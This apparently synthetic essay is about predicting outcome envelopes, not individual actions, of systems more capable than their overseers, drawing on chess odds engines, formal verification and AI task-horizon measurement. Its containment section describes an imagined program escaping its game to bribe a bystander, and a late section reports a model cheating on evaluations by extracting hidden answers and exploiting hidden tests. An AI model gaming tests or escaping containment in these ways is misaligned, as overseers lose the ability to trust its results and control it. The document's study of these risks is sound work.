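# Predicting Property Envelopes Rather Than Actions in Systems More Capable Than Their Overseers

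## Predicting properties instead of actions

People who rely on a system that outperforms them can sometimes predict where its actions will lead, even though they usually cannot predict the actions themselves. A chess amateur who could not guess a single move of a strong engine can still predict that the engine will win, and an engineer who could not list every manoeuvre of a collision-avoidance system may be able to show that none of them ends in a collision. These predictions are about a *property envelope*, a set of outcomes or behaviours within which someone expects a system to stay, whatever actions it takes. The *overseer* is the person, team or weaker system whose job is to judge or limit the more capable one.

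Two groups of researchers came to the subject separately. Computer scientists have been proving properties of programs for more than half a century, though mostly of programs that aren't considered intelligent. Writers on artificial intelligence came to it later, when they asked what anyone could know about a machine more capable than its makers, and their first answer was negative.

### Vinge's principle

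The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had trouble writing stories about minds greater than human ones, because an author cannot work out the plans of a character who plans better than the author does. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, generalizes this into the rule that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue made could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so in building it they gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves.

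Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes the same argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. The proof rules out only accurate prediction of every decision, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical predictions could still beat chance.

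The claim also concerns unaided prediction. A reader of Arbital's entry objected that a patient person could work out Deep Blue's exact moves by executing its program with pencil and paper. That is true, and the entry allows for it with the words "without machine aid". An overseer with a copy of a program can also run it on a computer. But a run gives the action for one position, at about the time the system itself would act. This is little help to someone who has to approve a design before knowing which positions will come up.

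*Vingean uncertainty* describes how an observer who grows more confident of a chess program's strength becomes surer of the game's result but less sure of the program's next move. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, applies the idea to present systems. It concludes that the more capable an AI with the wrong goals is, the harder it becomes to write a concrete story of how it would do harm, so the lack of such a story is not evidence of safety.

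### RandomBlue

Being sure of the result while unsure of every step can be inconsistent for an ideal reasoner, as a thought experiment shows. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, and an amateur who declines to guess which one Deep Blue will play gives each a probability of 5%. This forecast is well calibrated, since one in twenty of the events to which the amateur assigns 5% occurs. A second player, RandomBlue, draws each move at random from the probabilities the amateur would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The amateur's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players on every turn, yet the amateur expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

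This combination is impossible for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner could multiply the probabilities of the individual moves in a game to get the probability of that game, then add the probabilities of all the games a player wins to get that player's chance of winning. If it made the same move forecasts for two players in every position, it would have to give them the same chance of winning against the same opponent.

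A position with two moves shows how the amateur can forecast the result without being able to forecast the move. Suppose one of the moves, A or B, wins by force and the other loses, and the amateur cannot work out which is which. A strong player finds the winning move 98% of the time, so the amateur's forecast for that player is 50% on A, 50% on B, and 98% on a win. For a player who tosses a coin, the amateur's move forecast is the same, but the forecast of a win is 50%. An unlimited reasoner would know which move wins, because the rules of chess settle it, and would put 98% on that move for the strong player and 50% for the coin-tosser. The amateur knows only the correlation between the strong player's move and the winning move, and can know it without knowing either move.

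For the same reason, when Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible, the amateur concludes that the move is better than it looks. If RandomBlue made the same move, the amateur would conclude that it had randomly picked a blunder, and would expect to win sooner.

In the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers where knowledge of the correlation comes from. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G, and admits being too weak a player to tell their moves apart. Asked for either man's next move, Yudkowsky would name the same one. The belief that Kasparov is the better player is still testable, because it means putting more probability on the class of final positions that are wins for Kasparov. A draw or a loss would count against it.

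The essay's other example is a ride to the airport in a strange city. The passenger cannot predict any of the turns but confidently predicts the arrival. To do so, the passenger has to know that the driver wants to get there, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city. The prediction does not depend on the starting point or the streets taken. The pattern also holds for systems with little intelligence. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature months ahead without knowing when the heating will come on.

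### What counts as a property envelope

To state this precisely, let a *trajectory* be the whole sequence of states and actions in one run of a system, and let E be a set of acceptable trajectories. An overseer who claims a property envelope then claims, under stated assumptions, one of the following:

- every trajectory that the system can produce lies in E;
- a trajectory τ lies in E with probability at least 1 − δ, or Pr(τ ∈ E) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of failure that the overseer tolerates.

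In Kasparov's game against Mr. G, E contains every game that Kasparov wins, δ might be 0.2, and the assumptions include that Kasparov is well and wants to win. The claim does not include any particular move.

Such a claim can easily mean little. If E is the set of all trajectories, every system satisfies the claim. δ bounds the chance of failure in a single run, so even with δ = 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent runs can be as high as 63%. The bound also assumes a particular mix of tasks and circumstances and may not hold for another.

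*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this last point with six hypothetical self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%. One fails mainly on winding roads, another mainly in fog, and two more in no simple pattern. The average doesn't help a passenger decide whether to get in. A passenger in the car that fails on winding roads can keep to straight ones and have a much tighter envelope, but that envelope depends on an extra assumption about the route. More generally, the paper recommends predicting indicators such as performance or safety when predicting a system's full behaviour is unnecessary or impractical, partly because people often use AI to get outputs they could not have thought of.

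An overseer can obtain an envelope in four ways. The first is to measure past results, as chess federations do when they turn old games into ratings. The overseer then has to assume that the next opponents and conditions resemble the old ones. The second is to prove the envelope from a model of the system. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give the example of seL4, an operating system core built with formal proofs of its properties after what they call a "gargantuan effort". With a proof, the only remaining doubt is whether the model matches the machine.

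A third method is enforcement, in which a component between the system and the world blocks or replaces any action that would leave E. The overseer then need not understand the system at all, but the component has to recognise every violation in time, and nothing may bypass it. Finally, an overseer can extrapolate from samples to cases that no sample contains, for instance from a test of a thousand queries to a failure that occurs once in a million, or from small models to a large one. Extrapolation requires the strongest assumption of the four, that a trend continues past the data, but it is the only method available for events too rare to measure in systems too complicated to model.

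### Safety and liveness

Some envelopes are easier to check than others, and the most useful way to divide them comes from the study of ordinary programs. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeating forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, just as E is a set of trajectories, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set.

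A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, any execution that violates the property has a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider's examples include mutual exclusion, where the bad thing is two processes running a protected section of code at once. For software that handles money, "never pays out more than £500" is a safety property, and a payment of £501 violates it at the moment of payment.

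A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as that the program finishes or that every request gets an answer. Formally, every finite beginning of an execution can be continued in some way that satisfies the property. No observer can therefore detect a violation while an execution is running, because even a request that has waited a year may still be answered.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, the safety property is the smallest one that contains P. The liveness property contains every execution except any that are in that safety property but not in P, so the intersection of the two is exactly P. For example, "the program stops with the right answer" is the intersection of "the program never stops with a wrong answer" and "the program stops".

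Safety and liveness properties are also proved differently. To prove a safety property, one shows that the starting state is acceptable and that every step from an acceptable state leads to another acceptable state. To prove a liveness property, one finds a quantity that keeps decreasing until the good event happens. Since the quantity cannot decrease forever, the event must eventually happen.

Most of what overseers want to guarantee about powerful systems is safety in this sense, and a monitor can act on a violation because it occurs at a definite moment. Adding a deadline turns many liveness requirements into safety requirements. For example, "answers eventually" is a liveness requirement, but "answers within an hour" is a safety requirement because it is violated once an hour passes without an answer. However, a system can meet many safety requirements by doing nothing, just as a car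 avoids hitting anyone if it never leaves the garage. A claim that allows a failure rate δ falls outside Alpern and Schneider's scheme, because a failure rate describes a whole population of runs and no single execution can violate it.

### Language agents

Overseers currently want envelopes most for *language agents*. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities it computes from the text so far. A language agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code shell or an email account. Software around the model supplies the task, runs each tool command the model writes, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or a limit stops it. An agent's trajectory includes every command, every web page returned and every file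 changed.

Yudkowsky's passenger knew what the driver wanted and that the driver could drive. An overseer can't be sure of a language agent's goals or its competence. Researchers at Anthropic argued in 2026 that large language models are by nature dynamical systems, not optimizers, meaning they move through a space of states without necessarily steering toward a goal. They found that when models spontaneously reasoned for longer than usual on a problem, their errors became much more incoherent, varying from one attempt to the next. This weakens any forecast of the form "it wants X and is competent, so X will happen".

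We can't fill this gap by asking the agent, because agents can be overconfident about their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chances of completing a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate.

### Options the overseer never considered

A critic of this approach can object that the overseer relies on their own imagination to define E and the assumptions. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an agent as strongly uncontainable when it can win by using facts its overseers do not know, so that they would not recognise the winning plan even if they saw it. An eleventh-century householder shown a drawing of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, would not see it as a way to cool the house, although they would understand running river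 water over the walls.

Even in a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, a program could act outside the game, because the computer running it is in the real world. A person can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so within the rules the best program in the world can only draw. But the entry imagines a program that modulates its transistors to make a radio, reaches the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face.

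The effect of unconsidered options on a prediction depends on whether the system's competence makes the predicted property more or less likely. We can be confident that Deep Blue will win because it can find moves that nobody considered. But if we predict that an agent will stay inside its test environment, an unconsidered option can only make the prediction less reliable, and a more capable agent has more of them. The confidence people take from the chess example therefore applies to envelopes that contain the system's goal, but not to those that obstruct it.

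Some limits do not depend on anyone's imagination. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no degree of intelligence lets a system prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it was hard, and their example of a proof checker is only 300 lines of code. An overseer could refuse to run any action that lacks a machine-checked proof of compliance, without having to trust the proof's source. Yampolskiy collects weaker arguments for predictable limits, such as that we know enough chemistry to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Yampolskiy also gives counterarguments: people keep finding surprising exploits in human psychology, and people in earlier centuries also thought they knew the rules.

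The reply seems right about mathematics but incomplete about machines. A proof that a program never sends data over the network does not cover the radio made of transistors. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this. They want secure hardware that detects tampering, and they list bounding the gap between a physical device and its formal model as an unsolved challenge. An overseer who proves that a system stays within an envelope has to ask what the formal model left out, instead of what the system might think of. That is a smaller question, and engineers have some practice in answering it.

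### Rice's theorem

The other standing objection comes from the theory of computation. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that, in its usual modern form, covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. "Never produces a harmful output" is one of these properties.

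*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. Suppose such a procedure existed. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I and then performs a harmful act. The new program would do harm if and only if T halts, so the procedure could be used to decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

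The proof is sound, but it is about *every* program, whereas an overseer has to deal with one and can often choose which. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves note that the halting result does not make every individual program unpredictable, and that engineers verify restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling. They doubt that this helps with a superintelligence, which would run arbitrary programs and take the state of the world as its input. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes even the general result, arguing that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine's containment or morality is decidable.

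Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem and work within its limits. They start from components with a proven property and combine them only by operations that preserve it, which gives an unlimited supply of systems that have the property by construction. A single pass through a neural network always finishes, and its input has a fixed length of L bits, so a verifier could in principle check all 2^L inputs, though not in practice. Melo and colleagues prefer to put a judge behind the network, a function that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. The guarantee fails when a language model runs in an agent loop, because the loop may never end and the judge has only examined single outputs. A hard cap on the number of steps restores decidability. They admit that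 the difficult part is writing the judge's *specification*, a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) answers Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, conceding that safety is decidable for any one fixed, finite system. But in the worst case, checking even that system is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Unless a widely held conjecture is false, no verifier can therefore be sound (never passing an unsafe system), complete (passing every safe one) and fast. If the system can rewrite itself without restriction, no algorithm can decide in general whether the next version keeps the property that the present version has.

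An overseer can deal with this by giving up completeness, as a compiler's type checker does. The type checker rejects some programs that would have run correctly, and in return certain errors never occur in the programs it accepts. An overseer can apply the same policy to self-modification by permitting only changes that come with a checkable proof, even though this rules out many harmless ones. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the "structural sacrifices", which is a fair description because the rule restricts how a system can change itself.

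Tegmark and Omohundro, who are optimistic about proof, still expect that powerful systems carrying proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they call "far too messy" for easy verification. They propose using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Without such a rewrite, the overseer of a language agent can prove properties of the software around the model, such as its permissions and step limit, but must learn about the model itself by observing its behavior.

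## Chess engines that start without a piece

For decades, chess players have used ratings to predict results without predicting moves. A rating is a single number, computed from past games, that predicts only how many points one player will take from another. It contains no information about a player's openings or style, which makes it one of the purest examples of a measured envelope.

Most chess federations and websites use the method of the physicist Arpad Elo or a descendant of it. A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's, the formula is

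expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A rating gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.909, and a gap of 800 gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.990. An expected score is a little less specific than a chance of winning, because 0.75 could mean three wins and a loss or two wins and two draws in four games.

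After each game the federation adds K × (result − expected score) to the player's rating, where K is a constant such as 20. With that K, a favourite with an expected score of 0.909 who lost would drop about 18 points. These updates correct inaccurate ratings gradually, so a fast-improving teenager can be much stronger than their rating indicates.

The formula assumes that one number per player is enough to predict results. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B is rated 200 above C, then A should average 0.909 points per game against C, even if they have never met. But a rating averages over a player's usual opponents, and an unusual opponent can do far better than the formula predicts, as attacks on superhuman Go programs have shown.

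Ordinary games between people and the best engines are nearly useless for measuring the gap in strength. A 30-game match would most likely end 30–0 whether the gap was 800 rating points or 1,200. The old remedy is for the stronger player to give odds by starting without a pawn or a piece. A large enough handicap brings the score closer to even, which makes each result informative again.

### Rook odds in Jerusalem

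Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built around a neural network, and it plays far better than any human. Since late 2023, volunteers have run versions of it on the chess site Lichess that start the game without a knight, a rook or the queen. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman hosts most of these "odds bots" on home computers.

On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met at the Jerusalem Club to play the bots for prize money. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the engine won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' average rating from FIDE, the international chess federation, was 2166, around the level of a strong club player or a junior master.

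Those results are enough to rate the engine, handicap included. It scored 18 + 8/2 = 22 points out of 31. Solving the Elo formula for d gives

d = 400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155,

so its performance rating was 2166 + 155 = 2321. That is also the estimated break-even rating, the level at which a human opponent should score 50% against an engine that starts a rook down.

The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 2220 to 2460 if the games are treated as independent. Leela Chess Zero puts the true break-even point near 2400, the level of an international master, partly because 12 of the 17 rook-odds players were aged 12 to 23 and probably underrated. The engine also did better against stronger opposition, with a performance rating of 2417 in 17 games against titled players. Under the Elo formula, a player's performance rating should not depend on the strength of the opponents.

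The engine's settings assume an opponent good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening goes well for the human, the engine often allows a draw by repetition. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and give the engine more chances to win.

The games followed a pattern, even though nobody could have listed the engine's moves in advance. The engine kept positions complicated until its opponent overlooked something, and the five human winners simplified into winning endgames. By Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with those of another strong engine, nobody won with less than 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%.

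### Break-even ratings and the clock

At the same slow time limit, Leela Chess Zero estimates the break-even rating for knight odds at about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster. Only two Jerusalem games used knight odds, and the engine won both, so the estimate is based mainly on experience from other games.

Estimates for queen odds come from blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) reports a survey of games that a network trained only on the White side played in March and April 2025, at three minutes plus two seconds a move. The estimated break-even rating for an opponent, on the Lichess blitz scale, was 2767 when the engine had White and 2607 when it had Black. An overseer who used the average of the two would be off by about 80 points in every game.

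A Lichess rating isn't comparable with a FIDE rating, because a rating has meaning only relative to the pool of players that produced it. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a 2026 challenge in which the engine gave up its queen for a knight. One set of games gave a performance rating of about 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale, 2860 on Lichess's and 3036 on Chess.com's.

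The time limit matters even more than the pool. Leela Chess Zero compares the Jerusalem result with 59 rook-odds blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The engine won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against an average rating of 2714, for a performance rating of 2909. So the same handicap was worth nearly 600 points less to the humans in blitz than in slow chess. Usual estimates put the improvement in people's play between those speeds at around 500 points.

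Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, explains that extra time helps the side with more material much more than it helps the engine. A person who is a rook up already has a winning position and only needs to avoid mistakes, which depends mostly on having enough time. At knight odds, the early bot performed at about 2700 FIDE in blitz and 2630 in longer games. In bullet, at one minute plus one second a move, it won 178 games, drew 2 and lost none against opponents averaging 2560. An envelope such as "rook odds are even for a 2400 player" therefore also needs to specify the time control.

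People have poor intuitions about these trade-offs. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost a blitz match to the engine Leela 14–2 at knight odds and then another 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. Nakamura had expected the bigger handicap to make more of a difference. By the Elo formula, the engine was 338 points ahead in the first match and 130 in the second, so the change from knight to rook odds was worth about 200 points, though Kaufman had upgraded the hardware between the matches. Textbooks value a rook at five pawns and a knight at three, but Leela Chess Zero's estimates for the starting position are closer to four and three.

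### Who keeps playing

By 6 December 2025, the odds bots had played 1,002,197 games, including 697,911 at queen odds. That many games makes the sampling error very small, but the players chose whether to play and when to stop, which could bias the results.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a player's analysis of the Lichess record, argues that these choices make the engine look stronger than it is. Once people win regularly, they get bored or move to a smaller handicap, whereas people who keep losing often find it interesting and carry on. Players also tend to play as fast as the engine, and so play worse than usual. A commenter added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. The analyst guesses that break-even ratings fitted to this record are a couple of hundred points too high.

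The effect can be large. Suppose ten players have the same rating, but five would score 70% against the bot and the other five would score 30%. If they all played the same number of games, the group would break even. If each of the first five stops after 10 games and each of the others plays 100, the pooled human score is 34%, and the formula rates the bot about 120 points too high.

A player's choice of when to stop can also bias the results in the human's favour. A commenter with a Lichess blitz rating around 2470 played about 70 games at queen odds, losing the first few and continuing until their overall score passed 50%. A single enthusiast can distort the results too, as when one user who had played more than a thousand games caused a spike in the analyst's graphs.

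The Jerusalem event avoided most of this with a fixed schedule and prize money, but it had only 31 games. First-round winners moved on to knight odds instead of playing a second game at rook odds, so the second rook-odds games excluded the engine's most successful opponents. A single result can also change the rating substantially in such small samples. Over the five games at two-knight odds, the engine's performance rating was 1743, or 1813 if a drawn game in which the computer had crashed is counted as a win. The organisers suspect that the real figure against adults is nearer 2000.

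The 2026 queen-for-knight challenge tested whether the forecasts hold for individual players. It offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Titled players played more than 400 games at three minutes plus a second a move. Several were rated above the bot's performance rating, so they were favourites under the formula. Only one, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead, winning 20–14 after a losing first day. The runner-up scored 25–32, and the Leela Chess Zero project reports that nobody else came close. Xiong credited his win to earlier practice against the queen-odds bot. Exploiting an extra piece against a machine is evidently a learnable skill, different from the one that ordinary ratings measure.

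### New networks and search settings

The envelope also moved because the developers kept improving the engine. The estimates below use different scales and time limits, as their sources do.

| Handicap | Early 2024 | 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | about 2630, FIDE, rapid | about 2600, FIDE, classical | no new estimate |
| Rook | 2300–2500, FIDE, rapid (a forecast) | about 2400, FIDE, classical | no new estimate |
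| Queen for knight | about 2250, Lichess, rapid | no estimate | about 2860, Lichess, blitz |
| Queen | about 1800, Lichess, rapid | 2767 as White, 2607 as Black, Lichess, blitz | no new estimate |

The engine improved greatly between 2024 and the end of 2025, even though its knight and rook figures stayed the same. The 2024 figures were for rapid games, while the later ones were for games in which the opponent had an hour and a half on the clock.

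The queen-odds bot clearly improved, even after a correction for time control. The early knight-odds bot was about 200 Lichess points stronger in blitz than in rapid. If the same difference holds for queen odds, the rating at which a player breaks even with the bot rose by roughly 700 points in a little over a year. A player who broke even at the start of 2024 could expect to score less than 2% by the spring of 2025. With the same correction, the break-even rating for queen-for-knight odds rose by about 400 points over two years. That bot never had its own network and used one trained for rook odds.

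An ordinary chess engine assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. When it starts a rook down, every move therefore looks losing, and deeper calculation leads it to reject the traps that a human would fall into. For the first year, the LeelaOddsBots developers only adjusted a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes the later improvements. Volunteers trained networks on hundreds of thousands of games in which one side played a piece down against a network that imitates people. In February 2025 they added "search contempt", which keeps the opponent's predicted replies at a human level however long the engine calculates, and this made the bots much stronger. In December a larger network for queen odds gained about 50 rating points in tests against other bots, enough to raise an expected score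 from 50% to 57%.

The rook-odds bot that played in Jerusalem used a year-old network. All of its recent progress had come from the search around the network. An overseer who re-measured only when the developers released a new network would have missed that progress. Overseers could make the same mistake with language agents, because a model's tools, surrounding software and reasoning time can all change while its name stays the same.

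### Tasks in place of opponents

A language agent has no opponent to supply a rating, but a task can take the opponent's place. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's *50% time horizon* as the human time for tasks that the model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, analysts run the model on over a hundred software tasks and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One can write the curve as

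chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with a different label on the axis. The logarithm of the human time serves as the task's rating, and the logarithm of the horizon serves as the model's.

The measured horizons have moved at least as fast as the chess estimates. In the 2025 paper, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had horizons of around 110 minutes. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected the best horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that seven weeks later a new model had already reached about 12 hours and the forecast looked much too low.

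The interval around those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was completing nearly every task in the test, so its limit was hard to estimate, just as a chess engine is hard to rate from a string of 30–0 matches. Harder tasks help by making the model fail more often, as removing a rook makes an engine lose more often. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of the tasks leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

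The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the older data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An overseer can therefore use the trend to decide how soon to re-measure, but needs the less certain horizon itself to decide whether an agent can handle an eight-hour job today.

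Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight line. Difficulty for the systems barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

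An agent that succeeds 50% of the time across a set of tasks may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer can't tell which group a task belongs to from human time alone.

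Selection also affects success rates from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In Elo terms, this is a gain of about 180 points. But OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to assign, and they may well assign harder ones as the agents improve, much as odds players change their handicap. If so, the figures understate the improvement.

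The average also covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models. Some successes included human help. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, in an earlier set of OpenAI figures, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

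Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons from test suites are a poor guide to such work. Naam compared the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length suggested by the same models' test results. The suggested lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. Naam estimated them from a general capability index instead of measuring them, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the index alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations in its November update, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A success rate by task length carries over to new tasks of the same kind, but it will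 probably not carry over to tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

### Ratings for oversight

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies Elo ratings to oversight, treating it as a game between an overseer and a more capable system that tries to get something past the overseer. Each side has a general capability rating and a separate rating for its role in the game. The standard Elo formula converts the difference between the two role ratings into the overseer's chance of success.

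Their main proposal is that a player's role rating stays flat while the player is too weak to grasp the task, then rises linearly with general capability, and flattens again once the player has mastered the task. While both sides are on the rising part, the overseer's success falls along the familiar S-shaped curve as the system pulls ahead. If the system reaches its upper plateau, further gains in its general capability no longer reduce the overseer's success. Tic-tac-toe has such a plateau because perfect play is easy to learn.

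For an overseer, this suggests choosing tasks in which extra strength eventually stops helping the stronger side. The curve doesn't show where that plateau lies in a task nobody has measured, and the history of the odds bots suggests that it is hard to guess. A decade ago, few players would have believed that an engine could give a master rook odds in slow chess.

### The known-goal condition

In chess, the rules define a win, the server refuses illegal moves, and everyone knows that the engine is built to win. The oversight games of Engels and colleagues also assign each side its goal in advance. An overseer can use a rating to forecast how often a system will achieve a known goal, but not to find out what the system's goal is.

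The odds bots allow repetitions when they are far behind, because of how their settings value a draw. Several players in the 2026 challenge noticed that draws were fairly easy to get. A forecaster who assumed the bots were trying to win at all costs would have predicted too few draws, and could not have used the rating to correct the mistake, because two draws count the same as a win and a loss.

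Language agents can depart much further from the goal a test is meant to measure. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these runs, which were successes if the goal was a high score but failures if it was to do the task as set. To predict the model's behaviour in a real job, an overseer needs to know which of these goals the model was pursuing.

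A goal that an engine rarely pursues may also have little effect on its rating. Suppose an engine scores 90.9% against a group of opponents, with no draws, and someone alters it to throw one game in a thousand. Its expected score falls to 90.8% and its rating falls by about two points, far less than the odds bots have gained from a single change of network. Even an observer who knew the original score exactly would need roughly 400,000 games for the difference to reach two standard errors.

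## Solved games and the defeat of Go programs

A chess engine's rating measures its results against the opponents it usually plays. In some games, a player can have a much stronger envelope, one that holds against every possible opponent.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. A win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the player chooses each move with probability 1/3. Whatever the opponent plays, one of the player's three moves wins, one loses and one draws, so the expected score is 1/3 − 1/3 + 0 = 0. An opponent who knows this strategy in advance still only breaks even on average. Each of the player's moves is as unpredictable as a choice among three can be, but anyone can calculate the average result exactly.

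The guarantee holds only if the opponent can't predict the random draws. Uniform play also doesn't exploit predictable opponents, so it averages zero even against a person who always throws rock.

### Game value and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's winnings are the other's losses. A strategy assigns a probability to each available move in every situation a player might face. Let u(a, b) be the first player's expected winnings when the first player uses strategy a and the second uses b. The *value* of the game is

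v = max over a of min over b of u(a, b).

This is the most the first player can guarantee when the opponent knows a and picks the best reply. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that in a finite game where both players may randomise, the result would still be v if the second player had to commit first.

The *exploitability* of a strategy a is how far its worst result falls below the value:

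e(a) = v − min over b of u(a, b).

Therefore u(a, b) ≥ v − e(a) for every b. This bound is a property envelope that holds regardless of the opponent's skill, habits or intentions.

Suppose a player throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. The best reply is to throw paper every time, which wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so the player's exploitability is 0.1 per round. The same player breaks even on average against a uniformly random opponent, so the score would not reveal the weakness however many rounds they played.

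### Checkers

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The project began in 1989.

The proof worked from both ends of the game. One program worked backwards, recording the result of every position with one piece, then using those results to settle every position with two pieces, and so on. By 2005 it had settled all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until they reached positions in this database, which happens fairly quickly because captures in checkers are compulsory. They could skip most lines of play, because proving that a side can hold a draw requires only one good reply to each opposing move. The researchers needed to solve 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings.

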